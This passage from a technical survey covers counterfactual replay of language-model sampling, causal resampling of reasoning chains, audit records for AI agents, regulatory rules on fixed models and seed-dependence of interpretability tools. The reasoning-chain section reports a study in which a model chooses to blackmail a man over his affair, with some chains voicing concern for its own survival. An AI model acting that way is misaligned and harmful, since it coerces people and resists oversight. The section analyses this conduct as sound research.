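Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, for a short fantasy story about a captain. In the story it wrote, Captain Lyra finds a legendary island, reaches for its treasure and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue from there. With new sampling noise, the story departed from the original after a few tokens. With the original noise, the model repeated the next sentence word for word, and the story began to differ only when the captain sights the island. Maeve then wishes for her lost love and gets him back. The name change caused the different ending, because everything else about the computation was the same. But changing one token changes the context for every later token, so this does not show that the model associates the name Maeve with happy endings.

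They also took answers to 2,000 questions from a collection of real chats, changed one word in each answer, and regenerated the rest. They did this twice per answer, with Llama 3 8B and with a second model of the same size. Reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original than drawing new noise did. With Llama 3 8B, the Gumbel-max method kept the text closer than the inverse method did, as counterfactual stability would suggest.

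A third experiment shows that replaying the noise can reveal effects that comparing averages may miss. The researchers had Llama 3 8B generate census records for fictional people, switched each person's sex, and regenerated the income with the same noise. Income stayed the same or fell for most men switched to women, and stayed the same or rose for most women switched to men. Yet the original men and women had the same median income. The two groups could also differ in age, which the switch leaves unchanged because age comes before sex in the list of attributes. Given enough records, any correct sampler would give the same average effect of the switch, but the number of people whose income changed depends on the Gumbel-max method.

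Ravfogel and colleagues used recovered noise to test methods for editing a model. One method, MEMIT, changes weights to replace a single fact. They used it to make GPT2-XL, an older language model, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and then worked out how 500 ordinary texts would have read if the edited model had written them. Each text started with the first five words of a Wikipedia sentence and ran for up to 25 more tokens. For this edit and another made with MEMIT, the edit distance, which measures how much of the original text must be altered to produce the new one, was 10 to 15 percent. Few of the texts would have had anything to do with the Louvre, so an edit that changed only its target would have left nearly all of them unchanged. The other methods tested, which included steering a model's internal activations and further training on instructions, changed the texts more.

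When the same noise is replayed, an unedited model would reproduce each original text exactly, apart from rounding effects, so any other difference comes from the edit. The percentage is harder to interpret because a single early change can alter the rest of a text, and the edit distance counts all of those changes.

Of 75 original texts that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6 percent had counterparts that placed it in Rome, while the counterparts of the other 45.4 percent still mentioned Paris. Some counterparts also differed in other details. In one original, the Louvre was founded in Paris in 1308 by a Bernard le Gendre, and in its counterpart it was founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

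Researchers have since used shared noise for other purposes. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers the noise behind a piece of student writing and replays it with a different target score in the prompt, to get a better or worse version of the same piece. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives several models the same noise before comparing their answers. If two models each answer a question correctly half the time, independent draws make each model beat the other in a quarter of comparisons. With shared noise, they could always be right or wrong together, so every comparison would be a tie. The paper also shows that when people compare more than two models by judging answers in pairs, shared and independent noise can rank the models differently, however many answers they judge.

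*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the token that actually occurred. In the tea example, the edited prompt gives "coffee" a probability of 0.158, but replaying the noise raises this to 0.65. This is helpful if the aim is to keep the wording similar, but less so if the edit changes what a word means in its context, because the method favours the same token rather than the same idea.

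### Chains of reasoning

A reasoning model samples hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token affects the ones that follow. The chain of thought a user sees is therefore one sample from an enormous number of possible chains. Even if a certain sentence seems to have led to the answer, the model might have given the same answer without it, or written the same thing a few lines later.

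Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single chain is inadequate for claims about causes, and they measure causes by resampling. They keep the chain up to a chosen sentence, let the model write the rest 100 times, and compare the outcomes with and without that sentence. Their measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ_a p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a)),

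where p(a) is the share of continuations that end in outcome a when a sentence with a different meaning takes the original's place, and q(a) is the share when the original stays. D is 0 if the sentence makes no difference.

They applied this to a scenario in which a model can blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. Some of the chains that ended in blackmail contained sentences about the model's own survival, and the researchers tested whether survival was the motive. Because models often bring back a removed idea, the researchers resampled until the idea stayed out of the chain for good, and counted the attempts. Sentences about survival took between one and four attempts, the fewest of any kind, and their absence changed the outcome by a D of only 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan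 had larger effects.

This is good evidence that the survival sentences did not drive the blackmail in these chains. It is weaker evidence about the models' motives in general, because the researchers started from only 20 chains per model, all from one scenario and all ending in blackmail. The result also depended on removing the ideas completely. When the researchers replaced a sentence only once, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important.

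Resampling also gave different results from editing a chain by hand. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some themselves or took them from other chains, and the model generated others as natural continuations of the chain. The continuations reduced blackmail much more, in some cases to zero. Models often ignored or soon overrode the sentences from outside the chain, so experiments with handwritten edits can understate a step's importance.

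Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, apply resampling to mathematics. They define the importance of a step as its advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where s is the chain so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability of ending with the original answer when the model continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after adding the step. They estimate both by resampling 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. One of these remarks had no effect on the probability of its final answer. The other uncovered a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the probability from about 52 percent to 94.

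With fifty resamples, an estimated probability near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 10. Du and colleagues count a step as important only if it changes the probability by more than 10 points, so this error is too large for them to judge steps one at a time. Instead, they look for lasting jumps across the whole chain and require 95 percent confidence that a jump exceeds the threshold. By this standard, important steps were fairly rare, although chains for hard competition problems nearly always had at least one.

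Language models then tried to pick out the important steps by reading the chains. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance possible given the noise in the estimates. Training a model for the task helped a lot with chains that ended in a wrong answer and much less with those that ended in a correct one. So the text contains some information about which steps matter, but a person or model reading a single chain will often pick the wrong ones.

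Resampling takes a lot of compute, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that takes less. At the end of each reasoning step, the method uses the answer logits to determine what the model would answer if it stopped there. The answer typically went from short-lived guesses to a stable, confident choice, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning chains by up to 55 percent with little effect on accuracy.

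Du and colleagues found a more gradual pattern in chains where their small reasoning model ended with a wrong answer. The probability of that answer climbed gradually in 59 percent of these chains and suddenly in 24 percent. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different quantities. The answer a model would give now can change suddenly even when the probability that it will eventually reach that answer has been rising for some time.

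Even a correct measurement of one step's effect can mislead. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering or deleting a single step had little effect, and attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and picked reasoning chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. As they moved longer portions of each chain to a prompt without the hint, the share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually. The hint's influence was spread across many sentences, so an explanation that attributed it to a single sentence would be wrong.

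### The case against deterministic output

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) say that deterministic inference "kills" in *Stochastic CHAOS*, a reply to Thinking Machines Lab's work on identical answers. In their view, if a single sample is weak evidence, making a system always return the same sample makes matters worse. They argue that a language model represents a distribution over answers, and that reducing it to one answer per prompt hides the properties that matter most.

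They make four claims. Tests with one greedy answer per question underestimate both what a model can do and how easily a rewording makes it fail. Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models when researchers count successes over many samples may not show up when they score only the greedy answer. Methods that compare several chains of reasoning get worse when all the chains are the same. Greedy tests also miss rare but dangerous outputs.

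The last claim is the most convincing, because it follows from arithmetic. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 1,000 samples, its greedy answer may be harmless every time. A tester who draws 1,000 samples has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer, and one who draws 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. The claim about sudden abilities is plausible for a similar reason. If the probability of the correct answer to a question rises from 5 to 40 percent while a wrong answer stays at 45 percent, the greedy score remains zero.

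These are good arguments against using greedy output to judge a system that samples, but they don't count against repeatable output, because a system can sample repeatably if its seed is fixed. Hydari and Iqbal provide a short program that separately loads two copies of GPT-2, a small language model, and samples from each at a temperature of 0.8 with the same seed. The two copies should produce identical text. A tester can likewise draw 3,000 samples with 3,000 recorded seeds, find the three or so dangerous ones, and reproduce each for study. Joshi and colleagues miss this option when they list decoding without sampling as a requirement for bit-for-bit determinism.

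Their argument also does not rule out a fixed function to explain. They write that language models implement distributions and "not fixed functions", but they also describe a model as a fixed function from an input to a probability distribution over outputs. These statements are compatible if the first means only that the function does not return a single text. They also accept that bit-for-bit determinism is extremely valuable for debugging and for some scientific audits.

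Most of the dispute is resolved once people say what they want to know. A regulator who asks how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice needs the distribution of its outputs, and would learn almost nothing from one repeatable answer. A customer who asks why the chatbot gave him that advice on Tuesday needs the text he received and the random draws that produced it. He could use the distribution to find out whether the answer was unusual, but not why he got it and his neighbour did not.

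### Tools and live data

An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a database or a web search, and act on what they return. In the refund example, the model writes a request to look up the order, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before its next step. Hydari and Iqbal write the result as

O = 𝓔(A; E),

where A is the action that the program extracts from the model's text, E is the current state of the outside world, and 𝓔 is whatever turns the two into a reply. E can include databases, files, web pages, the time of day and the people on the other end of a conversation.

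The same agent can therefore behave differently on two days even with greedy decoding and perfectly repeatable arithmetic. On Monday the database shows the parcel as still in transit, and the agent tells the customer to wait. On Tuesday it shows the parcel as lost, and the agent issues the refund. The model is the same function on both days, but one of its inputs has changed. The new database record explains the refund, rather than anything in the weights or the sampler. A tool that responds too slowly can have a similar effect, because the program may try again or hand the case to a person.

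Small differences between tokens also matter more with agents. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that asks for active accounts in one run and for active or pending accounts in another. A couple of extra words might not matter in a chat, but here they change which customers the query returns, and that list becomes part of the context for everything the agent does next.

An agent's run is a function of its starting context, the random noise used in sampling, and all the replies it receives. These are enough to reproduce the run, by feeding the recorded replies back in the original order. Working out what would have happened with a different prompt is harder. The recorded replies still fit as long as the agent takes the same actions, but a different action may need a reply that nobody recorded. If the agent makes a new database query, a copy of the database from that day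 could supply the reply. If it escalates to a human supervisor, the engineer has to guess what the supervisor would have said, and the result depends on that guess as well as on the model.

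## Recording the specification for an audit

An audit depends on what was saved at the time, because a database reply or the state of a random number generator can't be recovered once the system has discarded it. Beaudouin and colleagues distinguish such records from explanations. They use "traceability" to mean the ability to find where something came from, such as the factors behind a decision, and auditors generally need logs for that. An explanation turns this material into something a person can follow. A complete log isn't necessarily an explanation, but without one an auditor may explain the wrong function.

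The right amount of detail depends on the reader. In an example from the same paper, a semi-autonomous car fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver only needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist. An investigator, for whom the record described here is intended, needs to know every part of the decision process.

### A record for one answer

Suppose a shop runs the refund program on its own server with Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights anyone can download. A customer writes "refund order please", and the program looks up the order and denies the refund. An outside auditor wants to reconstruct that decision. The table shows an invented record of the decision.

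| Entry | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | SHA-256 hash of every weight file | The auditor may load another release, or a copy rounded to 4 bits, under the same name |
| Architecture and code | Hash of the configuration file; exact versions of vLLM, PyTorch and the GPU driver | A wrong constant, such as one used to encode token positions, gives a working model with different answers |
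| Mode | Evaluation | Little here, because this model uses neither dropout nor batch normalisation; other networks may give different answers |
| Number format | BF16 | Near-ties between tokens can go the other way |
| Hardware and batch | One H200 GPU, batch-invariant mode on | Rounding may differ, and may depend on other customers' requests |
| Tokenizer | Hash of its files and of the template that lays out a conversation | The auditor cannot turn token numbers back into words or test a reworded request |
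| Context | Every token the model received, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved refund policy | The auditor puts a different question to the model |
| Sampler | Gumbel-max, temperature 0.8, then top-p 0.95, no top-k | The same random numbers can pick different tokens |
| Generator | Algorithm, library version and full state before the first token | The auditor can calculate how likely a denial was, but not why this customer got one |
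| Tool replies | The order database's reply, with the time | The auditor cannot replay anything after the lookup |
| Surrounding program | Versions of the parser, retry rules and time limits | The same text may lead to a different action |
| Output | Token numbers and the logits of the leading candidates | Nobody can tell whether the rebuilt system matches the original |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. But the hash only identifies the weights, much like the serial number that Suzuki and Wang do not count as an explanation, so somebody also has to keep the files.

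The shop should save the context as the finished list of tokens, not just the instructions for assembling it. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish an agent's state, which includes its memory, tools and surroundings, from the context that the program builds out of that state for one call to the model. If the shop has since revised its refund policy, rerunning the same search will add the new policy to the context. The auditor would then see a sensible answer, but to a different context from the one the model originally received.

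The order of the sampler's steps also matters, because two engineers could copy the same settings from the record, apply them in different orders and build different functions. Suppose the refund program chooses among its four actions with a temperature of 2 and a cut-off of p = 0.8. If the temperature is applied first, the three leading probabilities are 0.453, 0.255 and 0.214. The first two add up to only 0.708, so the sampler keeps the third action as well. If the cut-off is applied first, it uses the original probabilities of 0.637 and 0.202, which already add up to 0.839, and the program can never ask for clarification. The sampler that Karvonen and colleagues write out applies its cut-offs first.

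If a server draws random numbers for many customers from one generator, the numbers one request gets depend on how many the others have used. Giving each request its own seed avoids this. The shop should also fix in advance how it chooses the seed, for example by deriving it from the order number. Otherwise a dishonest operator could try seeds until the program gave the answer he wanted. Even an action with a probability of 0.019 would turn up after about 53 attempts on average, and a replay would still match the record exactly.

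Beaudouin and colleagues count the storage of decision logs among the costs of explanation. Text needs little storage. This model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes, and the shop saves them once. A context and answer totaling 3,000 tokens take up 12 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token, so a million such records need 12 gigabytes, not counting the logits. Privacy is probably a bigger obstacle than disk space, since the contexts contain customers' messages and account details.

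### Rebuilding the answer

An auditor with the full record can work in stages to find the cause of a mismatch. She first compares the hashes, then gives the saved context to the model and compares the logits for the first token. No random draw has happened yet, so a difference in the logits must come from the code, the number format, the hardware or the batch. If the logits match but the first token doesn't, the fault is in the sampler or the random number generator. If the whole text matches but the program takes a different action, the parser or the rules around it have changed.

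The auditor may not have the same type of GPU as the shop. The specification that Karvonen and colleagues use lists the architecture, weights, number format, sampler settings and seed, but not the hardware. Instead, they rely on a tolerance measured on machines they consider acceptable. The auditor can then establish that the shop almost certainly ran the stated model, though when two tokens are nearly tied, she may be unable to tell why one was chosen.

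Saving a model's internal activations would be a weaker safeguard than saving the generator's state. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, an operator could write any text, run it through the real model and save activations that match it perfectly. Matching activations therefore don't show that the model wrote the text.

### What a user of a hosted model can obtain

Customers of a hosted model can save their own messages, the settings they sent and the text they got back. They depend on the provider for most of the other entries.

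Providers promise more about the identity of the weights than about any other part of the specification. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, each model ID refers to one snapshot whose weights never change. Some earlier Claude models also have a short alias that moves to the newest snapshot, so a record for those models should contain the full dated ID. An ID is weaker evidence than a hash because customers cannot check it against a file and have to trust the provider.

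The guarantee also doesn't cover the whole system. Anthropic says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under the same ID, and that such an update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. In Hydari and Iqbal's notation, the ID fixes the model's probabilities P_θ but not the decoding procedure D_λ. An identifier that covers only the weights would not have revealed a bug that Karvonen and colleagues describe in Anthropic's service. The bug kept the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens for weeks, and some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters as a result.

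Even the settings in a customer's own log may be misleading. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. A customer's log could therefore show a requested temperature of 0.5 that had no effect on the output.

Seeds are even less dependable. OpenAI has offered a seed setting along with a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI says identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration behind an answer. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still recommends using the two together to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. But *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for the same interface, marks both as deprecated, which warns developers not to build on them because they may be removed. The page directs new projects to another interface, and in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is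 the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user complains of finding no seed setting in that other interface.

Even where a seed is available, setting it does not guarantee the same response. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, says it is "not uncommon" for answers to vary even when the seed and the fingerprint both match. Google Cloud promises only a best effort to repeat a response. Customers can use a fingerprint to detect that something has changed, but they cannot rebuild the earlier system from it.

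OpenAI's interface can also return the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, for models that support this. These are worth saving because they show whether a disputed word was only slightly more likely than another. With these probabilities and many repeated requests, a customer can study how a hosted model tends to answer, but only the provider could replay the answer the customer received on Tuesday, and only if it kept the full record.

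Customers can check a company's model much more easily when it is open-weight, because they can run their own copy. They can send the host questions with greedy decoding and compare the answers with their copy's, as Karvonen and colleagues did with several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Karvonen and colleagues also cite tests that show why such checks are worth making. Some hosts' versions of Kimi K2, another open-weight model, were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version in how they used tools.

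### What regulators mean by a fixed model

In a 2019 discussion paper on medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. Its examples included look-up tables and complex classifiers. The definition allows random numbers in training and rules out only random outputs and continued learning during use. It requires repeatability but not an explanation, so the table of 1,024 coin tosses would count as locked even though nobody can explain its entries.

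In 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to approve planned changes to a device in advance, and the agency completed its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended modifications, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model within it without a new application. This retraining may use random numbers, like any other training. The device may run a different function after each update, so its record needs a new hash and date for each one.

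In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper on machine learning that assists or works alongside people. The paper covers models that developers freeze before approval and excludes those that keep learning in operation. It does not rule out randomness in training. Freezing fixes the weights, but a frozen network can still draw random numbers when it runs, so its outputs may not be repeatable. The agency treats explanation separately, with some objectives for the people who use the system in operation and others for engineers and investigators.

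The European Union's draft rules for AI in medicine manufacturing separate the two conditions most clearly. The draft, *Annex 22*, comes from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of inspection authorities, which consulted on it jointly with the European Commission from July to October 2025. It applies to "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model in such a use must be static, with all its parameters finally set, and deterministic, giving identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, manufacturers should therefore not use a network for critical work if dropout is left on at test time, because it is not deterministic even though it is static, or if it learns overnight from each day's products, because it is not static even though it may be deterministic during the day.

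The draft uses "probabilistic" to mean that the output might vary, not that the output is a probability. A classifier that gives a tablet a 0.93 chance of being defective every time it is given the same picture is deterministic in this sense. The transfer from the section on arithmetic is a harder case, because it scored 0.9002 in one batch and 0.8998 in another. The draft sets no tolerance for such differences, so a strict inspector could object to any classifier on a server without batch-invariant arithmetic.

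The draft also excludes large language models from critical uses and presents this as a consequence of the two conditions, but it doesn't quite follow from them. A language model with frozen weights, greedy decoding and batch-invariant arithmetic gives identical outputs for identical inputs. A model that samples does too, if the random seed counts as part of the input, as it does in Suzuki and Wang's definition. There may be good reasons to keep language models away from critical decisions about medicines, but a lack of repeatability rules out only some ways of running them.

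PIC/S asks for explanation as well as repeatability. When testing a model, manufacturers should record which features of the test data contributed to each decision, using methods such as LIME or heat maps where applicable. Someone should review whether those features are relevant before approving the results. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. It had learned from a site that made sterile products, and at a packaging site it rated every incident low or medium because it could not find words such as "sterile". Each rating looked plausible on its own. Running the tool again would have produced the same ratings, but a review of the features might have caught the mistake.

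The draft does not restrict random training. It covers models that "obtained their functionality through training with data", and its glossary includes deep learning. However, retraining an approved model with a new seed would count as a change, and the manufacturer would have to document it and decide whether to test the model again. The manufacturer must also have documentation for any model from a supplier, which would be difficult with the hosted services described above.

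The draft is not yet in force and may change. It drew about 1,300 comments, and in February the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting moved this to early 2027, and Bhandari's column still called the text a consultation draft in November 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the announcement of a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, says that the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. Its first question for experts is how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models. Recording the state of the random number generator would make a sampling model repeatable, but a repeatable model can produce fabricated data and incorrect recommendations just as easily. Another of the announcement's questions is how reliably guardrails can prevent, detect or contain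 such outputs.

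## Separating the explanation method's randomness from the model's

A manufacturer could freeze a classifier, make its arithmetic repeatable, and still get two different explanations of the same decision, because the explanation method can itself be random. LIME, which the draft European rules suggest for recording the features behind a decision, uses random sampling. Other explanation methods train a second network, which starts from random weights.

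### Sampling error in LIME and Shapley values

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to randomly altered copies of the input, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. *Trusting the Explainers* (2022) applies this procedure to networks that predict whether students will pass a course, so the altered copies represent imaginary students. A second run generates different imaginary students and produces slightly different coefficients.

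The same paper uses SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. With 45 features there are about 1.2 × 10⁵⁶ orders, so programs often use a random sample of them.

Suppose the bank's fraud score rises from 0 to 0.8 only when a transfer is both large and to a new payee, and nothing else affects it. Adding the transfer's size changes the score by 0.8 if the payee is already there, and by 0 if it isn't. Each case covers half of all orders, so the Shapley value of the size is 0.4, and the standard deviation of a single sampled change is also 0.4. The average of n independent samples has a standard error of

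0.4 / √n,

which is 0.04 with 100 samples, 0.02 with 400 and 0.004 with 10,000. An analyst who draws 100 orders might report 0.37 for the transfer's size on one day and 0.44 on the next, although the network is the same.

The payee's true value is also 0.4. In every order, whichever of the two features comes second gets the whole 0.8, so an estimate of 0.44 for the size means an estimate of 0.36 for the payee. A ranking based on these estimates would put the size first, but another run could put the payee first. LIME has a similar problem because it keeps at most ten features by default. If the tenth and eleventh are nearly tied, a small error can drop a feature from the explanation.

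Taking more samples can make this variation as small as needed, although halving the error takes four times as many. Fixing the method's seed only hides the error, because a wrong estimate of 0.44 then comes out as 0.44 every time. A simple check is to run the method with 20 seeds, then repeat this with four times as many samples per run. If the spread doesn't roughly halve, sampling error is probably not the main cause. Even with unlimited samples, LIME would return only the simple model that fits best near the input, and that model may describe the network poorly.

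### Dictionaries trained with different seeds

The units inside a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one by one. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For a list of activations h, an SAE computes

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

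The first formula, the encoder, gives the strength of each feature, and φ sets most of the strengths to zero. In a common version, TopK, φ keeps only the k strongest features. The second formula, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active features to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts all the weights to bring ĥ close to h. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and label it, for example, as "percent symbols".

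An SAE's starting weights are random, and its loss has many local minima. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can therefore learn different dictionaries, and training them longer may only bring each closer to a different minimum.

The features in a dictionary come in no particular order, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching their features first. The usual measure of similarity between two feature directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A program pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. For example, if the first dictionary has features at 0 and 50 degrees in a plane and the second has features at 30 and 85 degrees, pairing the closest two, 50 and 30, gives a cosine of 0.94 but leaves 0 and 85, with a cosine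 of only 0.09. Pairing 0 with 30 and 50 with 85 gives 0.87 and 0.82, for a total of 1.69 instead of 1.03.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. They matched the features twice, by encoder directions and by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model, two SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42 percent. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so the threshold isn't especially strict.

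Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Pythia model. On average, about 35 percent of the features in one SAE's dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted where it would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. So if an auditor searches one dictionary for a feature and doesn't find it, the model may still represent it. This is a problem for anyone hoping to list all of a model's features to check that it will never lie, a goal they discuss in the paper.

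Starting every SAE from the same seed can create agreement between them that is only weak evidence about the model. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Another team had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the team's success probably depended on the shared seed.

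### What the unstable features have in common

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order, to see which features depend on the seed (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). For each of the 16,384 features in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar feature. About 52 percent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

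The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable features, and their labels more often described fragments of words. The researchers also removed random groups of features and measured how much this worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable features did much less damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to make up for their lower activity.

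Taken together, though, the unstable features from one run covered nearly the same subspace (a set of directions with fewer dimensions than the whole) as those from another run, so they were not just noise. Two dictionaries can cover the same space without sharing any features. For example, suppose one has the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other has (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The largest cosine between a feature from one and a feature from the other is 2/3, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. But either set can describe every point in three-dimensional space if negative amounts are allowed.

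Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial activations built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while features in the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing. Different seeds therefore gave different results even though the true features were the same. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model has the same origin.

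SAEs agreed even less in *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026), a study of networks trained to solve physical equations, such as those for heat flow. The researchers trained three networks for each of six equations, and three SAEs on each network. After they matched features between SAEs, the average cosine similarity was between 0.33 and 0.37, and only 1 to 2 percent of pairs were above 0.7. Individual features still tracked physical quantities, including one that followed a moving wave with a correlation of 0.83.

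Patil and colleagues conclude that the physical effect of removing a feature is stable even though the dictionary is not, but their evidence for this is weak. They measured the effects with only one sparse autoencoder per network, so they didn't test whether the effects stay the same when the dictionary changes. They also report that the size of the affected region had a standard deviation below 0.05 across networks for four of the six equations, but the table they cite lists standard deviations from 0.11 to 0.33.

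### One useful dictionary or a stable one

Paulo and Belrose interpret an SAE as one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistent features, gives a more hopeful view of training. It reports a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on a language model with suitable architecture choices. That score is the average similarity between matched features, while the 30 percent found on Llama is the share of features above a threshold, so the two can't be compared directly.

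Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries agreed more after longer training, but less as they grew larger. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features fell as training increased from 10 million tokens, then levelled off at around 8 percent by 10 billion. In an older kind of SAE, which penalises the total strength of the active features, only 0.3 percent of features were unstable. However, it accounted for less of the variance in the activations: 83.3 percent, compared with 89.2 percent for a TopK SAE with about as many active features.

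Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of that loss by pooling the dictionaries from several runs, keeping the features most likely to reappear, and briefly training a new SAE that started from them. The new dictionary had few unstable features and described the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, but producing it required training several SAEs.

Penalising large weights during training is a method that needs less compute. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tested this on SAEs for Pythia-70M, comparing three seeds. Among features still in use, the shared fraction rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But the penalty also eliminated about 90 percent of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 usable features out of 16,384 in one case. By these figures, the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to about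 600, and most of the percentage increase came from having fewer features to match. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with a smaller dictionary would learn similar features, but they didn't train one to compare.

The features that survived seemed more useful for controlling the model. When the researchers added a feature's direction to the activations while the model generated text, the output changed as expected in 13.0 percent of trials with the penalty and 6.3 percent without it. These figures cover only features with a valid label, which were 185 of the 300 sampled with the penalty and all 300 sampled without it.

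Even perfect agreement between seeds wouldn't show that a dictionary contains the model's own features. A method can be repeatable simply because its rule always selects the same description out of several. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, gives essentially the same directions every time. But in the physics networks, removing one of these directions typically had a much more diffuse effect than removing an SAE feature. On average, 80 percent of the effect was spread over 59 percent of the domain, compared with 32 percent for the SAE.

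Disagreement between seeds is more informative, since it can expose features that seem meaningful only because they can be labelled. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatically written labels could still score well. For a trained model, the evidence supports placing more trust in features that reappear across seeds and describing the rest by the subspace they share. It does not yet show that SAE training can make the whole dictionary stable without some loss elsewhere.

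### Several circuits in one network

Explanations can also differ when neither the model nor the method uses random numbers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a network small enough to check every possible circuit, meaning every subset of its components that connects the inputs to the output. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

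A network can compute XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same output for all four possible inputs, so the outputs alone cannot show which one a network uses. Looking at a single unit may not settle it either. For example, a unit might have an activation of 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are. This unit computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as "on", but AND if only those above 1.5 do. Later units may rule out one of these readings or be consistent with both.

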